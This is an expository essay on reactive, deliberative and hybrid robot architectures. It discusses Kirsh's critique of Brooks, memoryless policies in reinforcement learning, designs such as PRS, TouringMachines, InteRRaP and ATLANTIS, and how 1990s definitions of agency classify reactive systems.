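Kirsh sums up Brooks's approach as trading representation for control. If a creature looks in the right place at the right time and switches the right activities on and off, it does not have to store a description of the world or predict the results of its actions. He imagines a sugar-eating insect that lives among slow predators and has the same kind of layered wiring as Brooks's robots. The insect appears to choose between feeding, wandering and running away, although it never compares their consequences.

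He calls this kind of behaviour situation-determined, and his main example is a jigsaw puzzle, where the difficulty is visual rather than intellectual. A player does not need to think ahead, because a correctly placed piece never gets in the way of another. The player also does not need to work out the full shape of every piece, because trying a piece in the gap shows which corner matters, and an expert learns to spot that corner at once.

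Behaviour can be situation-determined without being purely reactive. The player sees different things on the table depending on what they are looking for, which depends on what they have just done. Kirsh excludes only reasoning from situation-determined behaviour. He adds that if "the situation" included everything in the player's head, almost all behaviour would be situation-determined and the term would be useless.

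A creature can manage without memory or concepts when it can detect enough cues from where it stands, and when no action that seems right at the time leaves it stuck later. A robot might recognise a door by detecting an upper right corner and a lower left corner in the right arrangement. This works as long as the robot stays upright and the doors remain the same kind.

### Where the exchange fails

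Making tea for guests shows what a purely reactive system can and cannot do. Pouring and stirring depend on what is in front of the tea-maker. But the number of cups and biscuits depends on how many people are coming, and the best place for a plate on the tray depends on what still has to fit and on the route to the parlour. Kirsh finds the same difficulty in any task that depends on what other agents will do, things out of sight, advice, problem solving or invention.

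A small amount of internal state helps with some of these tasks. A finite-state machine can store the fact that one event usually follows another. Kirsh thinks such a machine becomes unreliable when the present could lead to several futures that call for different actions. His own drive home is mostly automatic, but at one point he has to choose between the highway and Torrey Pines Boulevard, which he does by thinking about where each would take him.

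Systems without memory or concepts also have trouble using advice. If you hear that a friend has broken both legs, you expect to see someone on crutches and can recognise your friend from further away. You do this by attaching a new fact to a lasting individual, and Pengi, for example, could not represent lasting individuals.

Kirsh then gives separate arguments from perception, learning and control.

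His argument from perception begins with a robot that has taken a wrong turn and needs to go back. It has to recognise from behind what it previously saw from the front, so it needs a record that does not depend on where it was standing, rather than a snapshot of its earlier view. People sometimes avoid the problem by leaving markers along a trail, and many animals use scent. Grasping is difficult for a different reason. The right grip depends on an object's shape, weight, hardness and texture, and a table of every combination would be enormous, as Ginsberg also said of universal plans. The alternative is for the robot to work out properties such as the centre of mass when it needs them.

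According to the argument from learning, a robot that picks up Coke cans by detecting a red streak and a shiny circular surface cannot use those cues to pick up a coffee cup, even though the two tasks are much alike. Its designer can add another layer for cups, and another for each new task. A robot that represented both objects by the features that matter for grasping could reuse what it had learned.

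In the argument from control, Kirsh considers how a household robot would choose a midnight snack. If it opened the refrigerator and chose by hunger and thirst alone, it would ignore taste, appearance, comfort and diet, which people also care about. People might also skip a dreary breakfast in return for a voucher for a five-course lunch. No short, fixed ranking covers all such choices, so Kirsh concludes that the robot must be able to represent its desires separately and weigh them. It must also recover from failure. When the standard fixes fail, a radio repairer reasons about how the radio works, because the same symptom can have different causes. A robot that falls back on simpler behaviour cannot do that. Its designer could wire in a huge number of fixes, but would have to use concepts to work them out.

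These arguments support different conclusions. Kirsh says that the representations needed for grasping are not conceptual, and a robot could also transfer its grip from cans to cups using intermediate representations, without concepts. His case for concepts rests mainly on weighing desires, taking advice and recovering from failure. Even there, he often argues only that it is hard to see how a system could manage without concepts, so somebody might still find a way. Proofs came much later, including a 2025 theorem about what a system must contain to achieve many different goals. Kirsh concludes only that a plausible household robot will need symbols at least sometimes.

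In a 1992 doctoral thesis, Innes Ferguson turned considerations like these into three conditions for success without deliberation, which Wooldridge and Jennings quote:

1. The stimuli that determine the right action are always present and easy to identify.
2. The task has no global constraints, such as a deadline, that the system must reason about while it is running.
3. The designer can build the system's goals into its structure, with a ranking fixed in advance.

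The second condition fails in the example of the tea-maker's guests, and the third fails in the example of the midnight snack. The first can fail even when no desires, advice or deadlines are involved, as in the case of a robot in a corridor.

### Two junctions that look the same

A robot enters a corridor with two junctions. It has to turn left at the first and right at the second, and any other turn leads to a dead end. The junctions look identical, so its sensors give the same input at both.

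If the robot is purely reactive and deterministic, it turns the same way at both junctions and always fails.

It can do better by turning at random. Suppose that it turns left with probability p at any junction. It gets through if it turns left and then right, which has probability

p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

The random robot's chance of getting through is highest when p is one half, at 25%. If dead ends led back to the entrance, the random robot would get through after four attempts on average at that value of p, while the deterministic one would go round forever.

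One bit of memory lets the robot succeed every time. The bit starts at 0, and the robot sets it to 1 as it leaves the first junction. At each junction, the robot turns left if the bit is 0 and right if it is 1.

The difference grows quickly with the length of the route. If a route has ten identical junctions, with five left turns and five right, the best random robot succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, while a robot with memory needs only a four-bit counter to succeed every time.

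The bit is not a concept, and the robot does not deliberate. So a design without deliberation can succeed even when Ferguson's first condition fails, provided that it has some memory. Symbols without memory would not help. A planner that erased its database at every junction and rebuilt it from the current camera image would derive the same facts whenever it saw the same image and, unless it chose at random, would make the same turn.

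### Memory in the gripper

Now suppose each junction has a token on the floor, so the junctions still look alike, and the robot has a gripper with a sensor that detects whether it is holding something. If the gripper is empty at a junction, the robot picks up the token and turns left in a single action. If the gripper is full, it turns right. This robot always gets through, and its action depends only on its current input.

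The token serves the same function as the bit. As with Pengi's markers, whether it counts as internal state depends on where one draws the system's boundary, which in this case means whether one includes the gripper's contents.

*My Brain is Full* points out that a policy with k memory states is equivalent to a memoryless policy for a larger problem, in which each state combines a state of the world with a state of the memory. The same system can therefore be described either as having memory or as memoryless. When the token serves as the memory, the combined states are states of the physical environment.

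Luc Steels, at the Free University of Brussels, used the same trick in *Cooperation between distributed agents through self-organisation* (1990). His simulated robots explore a distant planet (Mars, in later accounts) and bring rock samples back to a vehicle. They have no map, and the rocks lie in clusters at unknown places. Steels rejected robots that reason in logic because each would need a computer the size of a powerful workstation, and nobody had a program that could turn sensor readings into the descriptions such reasoning requires.

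In their simplest form, his robots move in random directions and turn at random when they meet an obstacle. A robot picks up any rock sample it senses unless it is already carrying one, and drops its sample when it senses the vehicle. Two robots beside the vehicle may act differently because only one has a rock. The rock serves as a record that, unlike a stored bit, cannot go out of date. If a robot drops it, that robot or another can pick it up later.

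A robot can't work out the way home from the fact that it is carrying a rock, though. Steels ran simulations with 100 samples and between 8 and 256 robots. Adding robots shortened the time needed to find the samples, but not the time needed to carry each one back, because every loaded robot still had to find the vehicle by chance. A robot that kept track of its position could have driven straight back.

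Steels instead used a gradient field, a signal that weakens with distance from its source. A robot can follow the signal home, but if it has only one receiver, it must remember an earlier reading to tell whether it is getting closer.

Steels wanted the robots to form a path between the rocks and the vehicle that would strengthen itself while there were samples to collect and disappear afterwards. Biologists call coordination through changes to the environment stigmergy, a term first used for termite building. In *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg showed that it works with real robots, which gathered 81 scattered objects into one pile. Wooldridge and Jennings report that Steels's explorers came close to the best possible performance on certain tasks. That performance depends on marks and objects staying in place long enough to be useful.

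### General results on memoryless policies

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, analysed the general problem that the corridor illustrates. In their basic model, the Markov decision process, the system takes an action at each step, receives a payoff and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. If the system can observe that state and there are finitely many states and actions, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal, so a purely reactive system can do as well as any system with memory.

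In a partially observable process, different states may produce the same observation. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how much reward a system can lose as a result, using an example with two states and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of R and moves the system to the second state. In the second state, B gives a reward of R and moves the system back. The wrong action in either state gives −R and leaves the system where it is. Both states produce the same observation.

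Future payoffs count for less, by a factor γ for every step of delay. A system that could see the state would earn R at every step, which adds up to R/(1 − γ). A deterministic memoryless system always takes the same action, so at best it earns R once and loses R at every later step. Its total is R − γR/(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the possibilities compare as follows:

| What the system uses | What it does | Total payoff |
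|---|---|---|
| The true state | Takes the right action every time | 10 |
| Memory of its last action | Alternates between A and B | 8 at worst |
| The current observation and chance | Chooses A or B with equal probability | 0 on average |
| The current observation alone | Always takes the same action | −8 at best |

The alternating system may get its first action wrong, but every later action is right. Like the robot in the corridor, it needs one bit of memory.

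Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. They also conclude that the best random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, and arbitrarily worse than the best policy for a system that sees the state. These gaps are less serious than "arbitrarily" suggests, because they grow without limit only when one raises the stakes R or gives future rewards more weight. But no choice of R makes a memoryless policy good at this task.

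They still had a practical reason to study such policies. Estimating the hidden state takes a lot of computation and usually requires strong assumptions, for instance about the number of states. They write that saving computation is the only reason to restrict the search to these policies.

Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. This is a problem for whoever designs or trains the system. Once they have found the policy, the running system only has to look up its action. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, set Littman's result beside an example in which an agent going from an office to a printer may end up in either of two halls that look alike but need different actions. They point out that every deterministic memoryless policy in this example takes infinitely many steps on average to reach the printer.

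These results describe the worst case. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems, and that some standard learning methods often find good ones. States that look alike cause no problem if they call for the same action, so how much a robot loses by having no memory depends on the task.

### From limited competence to agency

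None of these results is about agency. Anyone who concludes from them that a purely reactive robot is not an agent needs to say which of the abilities it lacks is necessary for agency.

Purely reactive systems might be unable to pursue a goal over time. Wooldridge and Jennings come close to requiring this ability when they write that agents "do not simply act in response to their environment" but take the initiative. Read strictly, this excludes every purely reactive system. But they ask only that an agent *exhibit* goal-directed behaviour, which Steels's explorers do whenever they return with a rock, and in their survey they review reactive architectures as ways of building agents. They also write that really autonomous agents would have to generate their own goals. If all agents had to do so, most planners of the period would not count as agents either, because people gave them their goals.

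A stricter version would require the system to store its goal and keep pursuing it when nothing it currently senses points towards that goal. This rules out purely reactive systems but not reactive architectures in general, since a little memory may be enough. It is unclear whether even the robot with one bit of memory meets this requirement, because the bit records its progress rather than its goal.

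Another possible requirement for agency is the ability to consider options that are not present, as Kirsh does when he compares two roads home. Philosophers later called tasks that depend on absent or abstract things "representation-hungry". This requirement would exclude Allen, Pengi and the robot with one bit, however well they performed. It fits the received view of action and the planning tradition in AI, which adopted that view.

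Kirsh does not commit himself to the view that a creature without concepts cannot be an agent. He says that Brooks's robots will be little more than insects or lower animals unless they can manage their desires, which is a judgement about what they can do. He also describes the jigsaw player's moves as intentional, although perception guides them rather than concepts. The player has plenty of concepts, so this does not show that Kirsh would call a robot's moves intentional. But he does accept that some intentional actions are not guided by concepts, so he would need a further reason to deny that a creature without concepts can be an agent.

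## Hybrid architectures: reaction and planning in one agent

Reactive robots were quick but could not compare two routes. Planners could, but they were slow. From the late 1980s, many designers therefore put both kinds of component into one machine, without first settling whether a creature without concepts can be an agent. An earlier robot, Shakey, is the usual example of a robot that planned, but Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, point out that it also used reactive procedures to carry out the individual steps of its plans.

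A hybrid agent's planner and its reactive component can produce conflicting commands. If a child steps in front of a hospital robot carrying medicine down a corridor, the next step in the robot's plan is to go forward, but its obstacle avoidance system signals a stop. A robot that always followed its plan would hit the child, but one that always avoided obstacles could never push through a swing door, because the door is an obstacle too. Wooldridge and Jennings call the control of these interactions a key problem for hybrid designs, and the designs differ mainly in how they solve it.

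### PRS: one interpreter for plans and reactions

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky at SRI used a single program for both reaction and planning. Their Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS, has a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of procedures, and a stack of the procedures it is currently carrying out, which they treat as its intentions. Each procedure has a condition for when it is useful, which may involve a goal, such as leaving a room, or a belief, such as that there is an obstacle ahead. The same mechanism can therefore start a step towards a goal or a reaction to an event.

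The PRS interpreter finds the procedures whose conditions hold, chooses one and puts it on the stack. Its steps are mostly subgoals, which call further procedures when they are reached, so PRS can start acting on an incomplete plan. Georgeff and Lansky compare this to driving to the airport, where you choose a lane when you can see the road. Whenever PRS gains a new belief, the interpreter checks its library of procedures again and may drop what it was doing.

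Georgeff and Lansky tested PRS on a robot called Flakey, which played an astronaut's assistant on a space station. The robot planned a route, found its way out of a room and along several hallways, avoided obstacles, and stopped when something blocked its path completely. When a person at a keyboard simulated a fault in one of the station's jets, the robot interrupted its journey to diagnose it. They describe what the robot managed to do but don't report how often it failed. In *Real-Time Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand (1990) applied PRS to faults in the space shuttle's thrusters. The task suited a system with a library of procedures because astronauts already dealt with such faults by following written instructions.

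PRS settles conflicts with more procedures of the same kind, which rank goals or choose between methods. For example, one can put handling a jet failure ahead of fetching a wrench. PRS resolves some conflicts without these extra procedures. While one procedure is taking the robot down a hallway, another can make it veer around an obstacle. The second procedure responds only to the belief that something is in the way, and Georgeff and Lansky say its goal of staying safe is implicit. So even PRS, which keeps an explicit list of goals, has some that exist only in its design.

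In *TouringMachines*, Ferguson (1992) saw a risk in using one mechanism for everything. A system that must reason about each action may react too late. If it also reasons about when to stop reasoning, its designer has to make sure that that reasoning, too, ends. Ferguson preferred to assign urgent and long-term decisions to separate layers that use different methods.

### A child in front of two layered robots

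Innes Ferguson built TouringMachines, an architecture with three layers that run at the same time, for simulated vehicles that had to reach a destination by a deadline. The reactive layer contains fixed rules. One rule, quoted in Wooldridge's lecture slides *Reactive and Hybrid Architectures*, turns a moving vehicle by a set angle if a kerb ahead is closer than a set distance. The planning layer works out routes from a map. The modelling layer keeps models of its own vehicle and the others to predict when their goals will conflict.

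All three layers receive sensor data, and each can send one command per short time slice. Only one command takes effect, and two kinds of rule determine which. Censor rules can remove items from a layer's input at the start of the slice, and suppressor rules can remove commands at the end. No layer has permanent priority. For example, the reactive layer normally steers away from lane markings, but a suppressor rule removes that command if the vehicle intends to overtake.

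A delivery robot built this way could deal with the child as follows:

1. The sensors record the child's position, speed and direction. No censor rule applies, so every layer receives the record.
2. The reactive layer sends a command to stop. The planning layer sends a command to continue. The modelling layer has not had time to predict anything and sends nothing.
3. A suppressor rule removes the planning layer's command because something is too close, and the robot brakes.
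4. If the child stays there, the modelling layer predicts that the robot will be late. It sends the planning layer a message, and the planning layer finds a way around.

This depends on the designer writing the right rules. One of Ferguson's examples is a censor rule that hides a particular obstacle from the reactive layer, which is useful when another layer is already dealing with it. If the designer wrote a similar rule for people in general, so that the modelling layer could steer smoothly around them, the reactive layer would never receive data about the child.

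Jörg Müller objects that such rules become very hard to write, because any layer can interfere with any other. Wooldridge puts a number on the problem in his chapter in Weiss. If there are n layers and each can suggest m actions, the designer may have to consider

mⁿ

combinations. Three layers with ten actions each give 1,000.

Müller and Markus Pischel's own architecture, InteRRaP, stacks its layers instead. The bottom layer contains patterns of behaviour, the middle one plans for the robot alone, and the top one makes joint plans with other agents. A layer becomes active only when the one below it cannot deal with a situation and passes it up. Decisions travel back down, as the top layer gives partial plans to the middle one, which in turn calls on patterns of behaviour. Each layer deals only with its neighbours, so by Wooldridge's count there are at most

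m²(n − 1)

interactions to consider, or 200 in the same example. The price is that a decision may have to pass through several layers, and a fault in one can disable the rest.

In a robot of this design, the child's arrival would trigger a pattern of behaviour that stops the wheels, without involving the planner. If the child did not move and the bottom layer had no suitable pattern, it would pass the problem to the middle layer, which would plan a way around. If the obstacle were another delivery robot that used the same negotiation protocol, the top layer could negotiate with it over which of them should back up.

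Both robots stop for the child, but they might act differently a second earlier, when only a ball has rolled out of a doorway. The modelling layer of a TouringMachine could predict that a child will follow and slow the robot down. In InteRRaP, the bottom layer passes a problem upward only when it detects a situation it can't handle. If it has no rule that identifies a ball in an empty corridor as such a situation, the higher layers won't be called on.

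Wooldridge and Jennings also objected that hybrids were ad hoc. Logic provides a theory of deliberative agents, and Rosenschein had provided one for his circuits, but they doubted that designs in which several components compete for control could be analyzed formally. They argued that without a theory we might never understand why a particular hybrid works, or whether it would work elsewhere, though they admitted that people could disagree about how serious this is. The objection applies most strongly to TouringMachines. InteRRaP's strict order makes it easier to trace how the robot reached a decision, although Müller concedes that a more flexible design would be useful.

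### Memory below, prediction above

Erann Gat divided the software of his robots into three layers and called the design ATLANTIS. A controller runs simple activities such as following a wall. A deliberator does slow work such as planning. A sequencer between them starts and stops the controller's activities and determines when the deliberator works on a problem.

Gat distinguished the layers by the kind of internal state they use. The controller has none, or only momentary memory. The sequencer has memory of the past, and the deliberator makes predictions about the future. The lecture notes *the three-layer architecture* give the same division. When the child appears, the controller stops the robot because something is close. The sequencer can record that the way has been blocked for half a minute and switch to another activity. The deliberator can predict whether a detour would make the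 medicine late.

A three-layer architecture combines the kinds of system distinguished in the earlier dispute. The controller is close to a purely reactive system, the sequencer is a state-based one, and the deliberator plans. A robot with only the controller and sequencer could get through the corridor with two identical junctions, because it could count them.

The sequencer's methods came largely from James Firby's reactive action packages. A package contains several ways of doing one task, and if one fails, the program tries another. Müller explains that the approach allows a robot to fail as long as it can detect nearly all its failures. In Firby's system the planner hands tasks down, whereas in ATLANTIS the sequencer calls the planner when it needs advice. 3T, a later design by Peter Bonasso and colleagues, has a more powerful planner and moves all urgent reactions into the lowest layer.

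### How often to reconsider

A hybrid agent still has to decide when to reconsider its plan. It may chase something that is no longer there if it never reconsiders, but it may never finish anything if it reconsiders constantly.

In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced a simulated world called Tileworld for testing such choices. An agent moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets. Their agent used an architecture called IRMA. In Müller's description, a filter removes options that conflict with the agent's current intentions before the agent considers them. An agent heading for one hole could therefore ignore most others. In these preliminary runs the filter brought little benefit, probably because considering another hole took the program so little time.

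David Kinny and Georgeff followed this up in 1991 with PRS and a simpler version of the game, in which the agent only had to reach a hole before it vanished. They measured each agent's score as a share of the points available. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps the agent took before it reconsidered. "Bold" agents finished each plan before making another, while "cautious" ones reconsidered after every step.

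Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time thinking, but cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because they gave up sooner on holes that had disappeared.

Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one clock tick, and planning takes two ticks.

| Strategy | Ticks to reach a hole that stays | If the hole vanishes at tick 5 |
|---|---|---|
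| Bold: plan once | 12 | Walks seven more steps to an empty square |
| Cautious: plan before every step | 30 | Changes course at its next plan |
| Plan again only if the hole vanishes | 12 | Changes course at once |

The last strategy does well in both cases, and Kinny and Georgeff found that agents improved when they reacted to particular events, such as the loss of their target. This requires a reactive component that detects the event with little computation while the agent is busy with its plan. The result therefore gives a reason to build hybrids, not merely to look for the best interval between plans.

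The experiment also shows how much of the difference between planning and reacting comes from the time planning takes. If planning took no time, an agent could plan afresh at every step and respond to changes as quickly as Pengi. But the grids were small and the agent could easily tell whether a hole still existed, whereas a hospital robot may not know that a patient has moved to another ward.

### Chapman's objection and a spacecraft

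Chapman had dismissed hybrids in 1989, writing that they seemed "to combine the worst features of both approaches". He argued that planning took so much computation, and reactive systems were so short-sighted, that joining them did not help. He also thought the two had different purposes, since a planner solves a problem once and for all, while Pengi was designed "to lead a life" in a world where new opportunities keep arising.

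Chapman's alternative was to study how people use plans, as he and Agre had done in Boston. A plan can be short and easy to make if it leaves the obvious steps to the person using it. Some hybrids moved in this direction. PRS leaves the details of a plan open until it needs them. Ferguson writes that his agents treat plans as resources for action rather than strict recipes, which is almost exactly Suchman's position. Chapman's objection therefore counts most against designs in which a conventional planner is attached to a reactive system and must specify every step.

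In the best-known test of a hybrid, in May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the probe Deep Space 1, nearly 100 million kilometres from Earth. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule, and an executive carried it out and responded to events. A year before the flight, Müller had compared the way the executive worked to Firby's system. A third component diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft.

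The first run stalled because two parts of the executive were each waiting for the other, and the program failed to switch off the ion engine. A few days later, controllers ran a shorter, six-hour test in which they simulated several faults, including a camera that would not switch off and a thruster that would not fire. The program handled all of them, and the two runs together met all the experiment's objectives.

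This is strong evidence that such combinations can be useful. It is weaker evidence that they would work in busy buildings, because the spacecraft had no people moving into its path and its planner had plenty of time. Flakey did have to deal with people and corridors, but its builders reported less about its performance.

The stall also bears on Wooldridge and Jennings's complaint about theory, because it came from the interaction between components that had worked in testing. Before the flight, NASA researchers had built a formal model of another part of the executive and found the same kind of error. Researchers could therefore analyse at least part of a hybrid formally, but nobody had analysed enough of this one to catch the error that caused the stall.

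### Toto's map

Maja Matarić, a student in Brooks's group, showed that a robot could use a map without a separate planner. Around 1990, she built Toto, which followed walls with a ring of sonars and a compass. It recognised landmarks such as a wall on its left, a wall on its right, or a corridor. Each landmark had its own small behaviour, and the robot made its map by linking behaviours whose landmarks it had found next to each other.

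When Toto detected a landmark, it sent a description to all these behaviours at once. If one of them matched, it became active and signalled to its neighbours that the robot was likely to reach them next. If none matched, Toto assigned the new landmark to an unused behaviour.

To send Toto somewhere, a person chose a landmark. The behaviour for that landmark sent a signal to neighbouring behaviours, which passed it on through the network, adding up distances on the way. Toto chose its direction using the signal that had travelled the shortest distance to its current location. It repeated this as it moved, so if someone carried it to another part of the map, it could continue from there once it recognised where it was.

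Toto found the route, as a planner could, but without any component that held the whole map or a list of steps. It had representations, because its behaviours stood for places and could misrepresent them. It even had a modest world model, since the active behaviour predicted the next landmark. But it lacked central control and symbols that it could recombine.

Toto therefore weakens one argument for hybrids, that anything beyond simple reaction needs a deliberative layer on top, but it doesn't show much more than that. Places have neighbours, so a network of behaviours can mirror how they connect. It is much less clear how to distribute a choice between a breakfast and a voucher for lunch across such a network.

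### Slow and fast networks

In 2025, robot makers began to use a division that resembles the older one between planning and reaction. GR00T N1, which NVIDIA released that March for humanoid robots, pairs two neural networks. The slow one, a vision-language model trained on images and text, processes camera images and a written instruction about ten times a second. The fast one uses that output and the positions of the robot's joints to produce 120 motor commands per second. The robotics company Figure announced a similar system, Helix, the same year. Its slow network runs seven to nine times a second and its fast one 200 times.

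Both companies call the fast part System 1 and the slow part System 2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two kinds of thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow and based on reasoning. *Hierarchical Control*, a textbook section, makes the same comparison for layered controllers in general.

A robot walking at one metre per second moves ten centimetres between updates of GR00T N1's slow network and less than one centimetre between motor commands. The fast part produces these commands in batches of sixteen. If the robot carries out a whole batch before computing another, it can go about 0.13 seconds without using new sensor data, even if a child steps into its path, so it responds to new data less often than it issues motor commands.

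The slow network here does not control the motors directly, so there are no competing commands for a rule to choose between. Its output is one of the inputs to the fast network, which learns during training how much to rely on it. NVIDIA trained the two together. Designers therefore don't have to write suppressor rules like Ferguson's, but they also can't read a rule to find out what the robot will do when it is told to go forward and a child is in the way.

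A slow network also doesn't necessarily plan. A vision-language model can identify the cup mentioned in an instruction without comparing any sequences of actions. So a robot can have both a fast and a slow network without making the predictions that Gat assigned to his top layer.

### Whether the reactive layer is an agent

Hybrid architectures gave engineers a workable way to build robots. Ferguson thought that some real tasks might suit purely reactive systems and hardly any would suit purely deliberative ones, but that most would need both. This is a claim about performance, so people who disagree about what makes something an agent can both accept it. Those who think agents must reason can say that the planner makes the robot an agent, while those who think acting in the world is enough can say that it makes an existing agent more capable.

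The layers of a hybrid architecture have been described both as agents and as parts of an agent. Wooldridge writes in his slides that in a design like TouringMachines, "each layer itself acts like an agent". Ferguson, who designed TouringMachines, compares its layers to what Minsky called proto-specialists, which share one body and each serve one of its needs. That comparison makes them parts of an agent. But Ferguson also defines an agent as any goal-directed computational process that can interact robustly and flexibly with its environment. His reactive layer has continuous access to the sensors and motors, and he designed it to keep the vehicle going, less competently, if the higher layers fail. If an implicit goal such as avoiding collisions is enough to make a process goal-directed, the reactive layer might meet his definition by itself.

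The reason for counting Allen as a single agent applies here too, since a suppressor rule can remove commands that either the reactive layer or the planning layer sends to the shared body. By this standard, the whole robot is an agent, but neither layer is one by itself.

With only its reactive bottom layer, InteRRaP would still be a simple robot that stops for children. The upper layers alone could make plans but would have no way to sense or move. The reactive layer therefore has the better claim to being an agent on any standard that requires an agent to act in an environment.

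The newer robots are harder to separate into reactive and planning parts. GR00T N1's fast network learned to act on signals from the slow one, and without them it might produce movements with no useful purpose. So whether a reactive component could be an agent by itself depends on how its designers connected it to the rest of the system, and one cannot tell from its speed or its place at the bottom of a diagram.

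## How the definitions of the 1990s classified reactive systems

Under Ferguson's definition of an agent, the reactive layer of his vehicles might qualify by itself, but other definitions from the same years would exclude the whole vehicle. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten of these definitions and suspected that each came from the examples its authors had in mind. Some were thinking of mobile robots and others of programs that hold conversations, so it isn't surprising that they disagreed about what counts as an agent.

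### Two standards in one survey

Wooldridge and Jennings begin their survey with what they call a weak notion of agency, which they consider relatively uncontentious. It has four conditions:

- Autonomy: an agent operates without direct intervention by people, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent-communication language.
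- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes.
- Pro-activeness: it does more than respond to its environment, and can show goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative.

A purely reactive system easily meets only the reactivity condition. It has no internal state to control, and everything it does is a response to its current input, which seems to rule out initiative. Even reactive machines with some memory, such as Allen and Pengi, have trouble with the social ability condition, since neither has a language for communicating with other agents. Yet the same survey reviews both as agent designs.

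Their other standard helps to explain this. Under it, the simplest description of an agent must ascribe both beliefs and desires (or similar attitudes) to it. Wooldridge and Jennings treat a theory of agents as a specification and an architecture as a way of building something that meets it. A specification in terms of beliefs and goals limits how the finished machine can be described, but its builder may use symbols, wires or anything else. They also write that researchers who use "agent" in a stronger sense either conceptualise or implement the system in terms that usually apply to people, so conceptualising it that way is enough. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's circuits therefore qualify because their designers specified them in terms of knowledge and goals, even though the circuits contain no symbols for beliefs or goals.

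So ascribing goals from outside can reconcile the belief-and-desire standard with the reactive designs, but it is less clear that it can account for initiative. A purely reactive rover whose rule for "nothing nearby" is to drive on would set off across an empty plain although nothing had happened, and an observer might say that it had decided to explore. The rover takes the initiative if that means acting without an outside event as a trigger, but no purely reactive system can do so if it means that something besides the current input determines the action.

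The survey is consistent only on the more lenient reading, on which the right behaviour is enough. Even then, reactive machines have to be judged case by case, because a robot that stands still until somebody approaches takes no initiative in either sense.

Allen still fails the condition of social ability, because ascribing a goal to it doesn't give it a language. Wooldridge and Jennings probably meant the four conditions to describe the typical software agent, not to test robots. They suggest picturing such an agent as a process running under the UNIX operating system.

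### Permissive and demanding definitions

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) had one of the most permissive definitions. It counts as an agent anything that we can regard as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors to act on them. The textbook sorts agents into types, which Botti (2025) summarises in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*. The first type, the simple reflex agent, is purely reactive because it applies condition-action rules to its current percept and has no memory. Further types add an internal model, goals, a measure of how good different outcomes are, and learning. Russell and Norvig therefore counted purely reactive systems as one kind of agent.

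Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. They defined an autonomous agent as a system within an environment, and part of it, that senses the environment and acts on it over time. The system must also pursue its own agenda and affect what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify because its payslips normally have no effect on its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until it is called again. A thermostat qualifies because the heating it turns on changes the temperature it will sense next. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result, noting that extreme cases can be strange.

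Franklin and Graesser can credit a thermostat with its "own agenda", odd as that may sound, because they count any goal that another agent has designed into a system as the system's own. They also say that all their agents are goal-oriented, which they explain, in almost the same words as Wooldridge and Jennings, as not simply acting in response to the environment. A thermostat seems to do only that. It therefore fails the condition if it is judged by how it works, but meets it if a designer's purpose is enough.

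Franklin and Graesser also classify Brooks's can-collecting robot Herbert as an agent, but this is weak evidence that subsumption robots are agents. Herbert was one of the examples they used to develop their definition, so the definition was bound to include it.

At the other extreme, Vere and Bickmore's *A basic agent* (1990) describes Homer, a single AI system they built at Lockheed to plan, reason, perceive and act on its environment, communicate in limited natural language, and reflect on its experiences. Homer controlled a simulated robot submarine and understood about 800 English words. It planned how and when to carry out its orders, and it could answer questions about its past from a record of what had happened to it.

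This standard is far more demanding about an agent's thinking than about its senses. Homer perceived a sector 120 degrees wide, extending 150 feet in front of the submarine. The simulation supplied every object there as a discrete item, so Homer never had to interpret a camera image. Its planner also left obstacle avoidance to a fixed procedure.

By Vere and Bickmore's standard, neither a dog nor any robot from Brooks's laboratory is an agent, but they don't argue for that conclusion. They were describing what they meant to build. They also call it a "full cognitive level agent", which suggests that they might have allowed for lesser agents.

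### Having a goal and serving one

None of these definitions clearly specifies where an agent's goal has to be. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi made this the central question. His *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) treats autonomy as a relation that a system can have to the stimuli in its environment or to other agents. Wooldridge and Jennings cite him for their autonomy condition.

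Castelfranchi later set out the part about goals more fully in a set of slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011). He separates goal-directed systems, which have an internal representation of a goal that regulates what they do, from goal-oriented systems, which only respond to stimuli in ways that happen to serve a goal. He reserves the term "real agents" for the goal-directed kind. The two labels are easy to mix up, so "goal-governed" and "goal-serving" are clearer names.

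In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) describes a system governed by a goal as one that compares the goal with the world and looks for an action if they don't match. In a goal-serving system, the behaviour has a useful effect, which explains why evolution preserved the behaviour or a designer built it, but the system doesn't represent that effect. For example, the wiring of the robot that backs away from people keeps it clear of them, but no part of the robot compares its distance from a person with a distance it is meant to keep.

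Castelfranchi calls only goal-governed systems real agents because they are independent of their stimuli. If a room is at 20 degrees, a system with a target of 18 leaves the heating off, while one with a target of 22 turns it on, so the temperature alone does not determine the action. But other kinds of internal state have the same effect. A robot with a timer that makes it turn every ten seconds also acts differently on identical input, and a timer is not a goal. Independence from stimuli is therefore a reason to require internal state, but Castelfranchi needs a further argument to show that the state must represent a goal.

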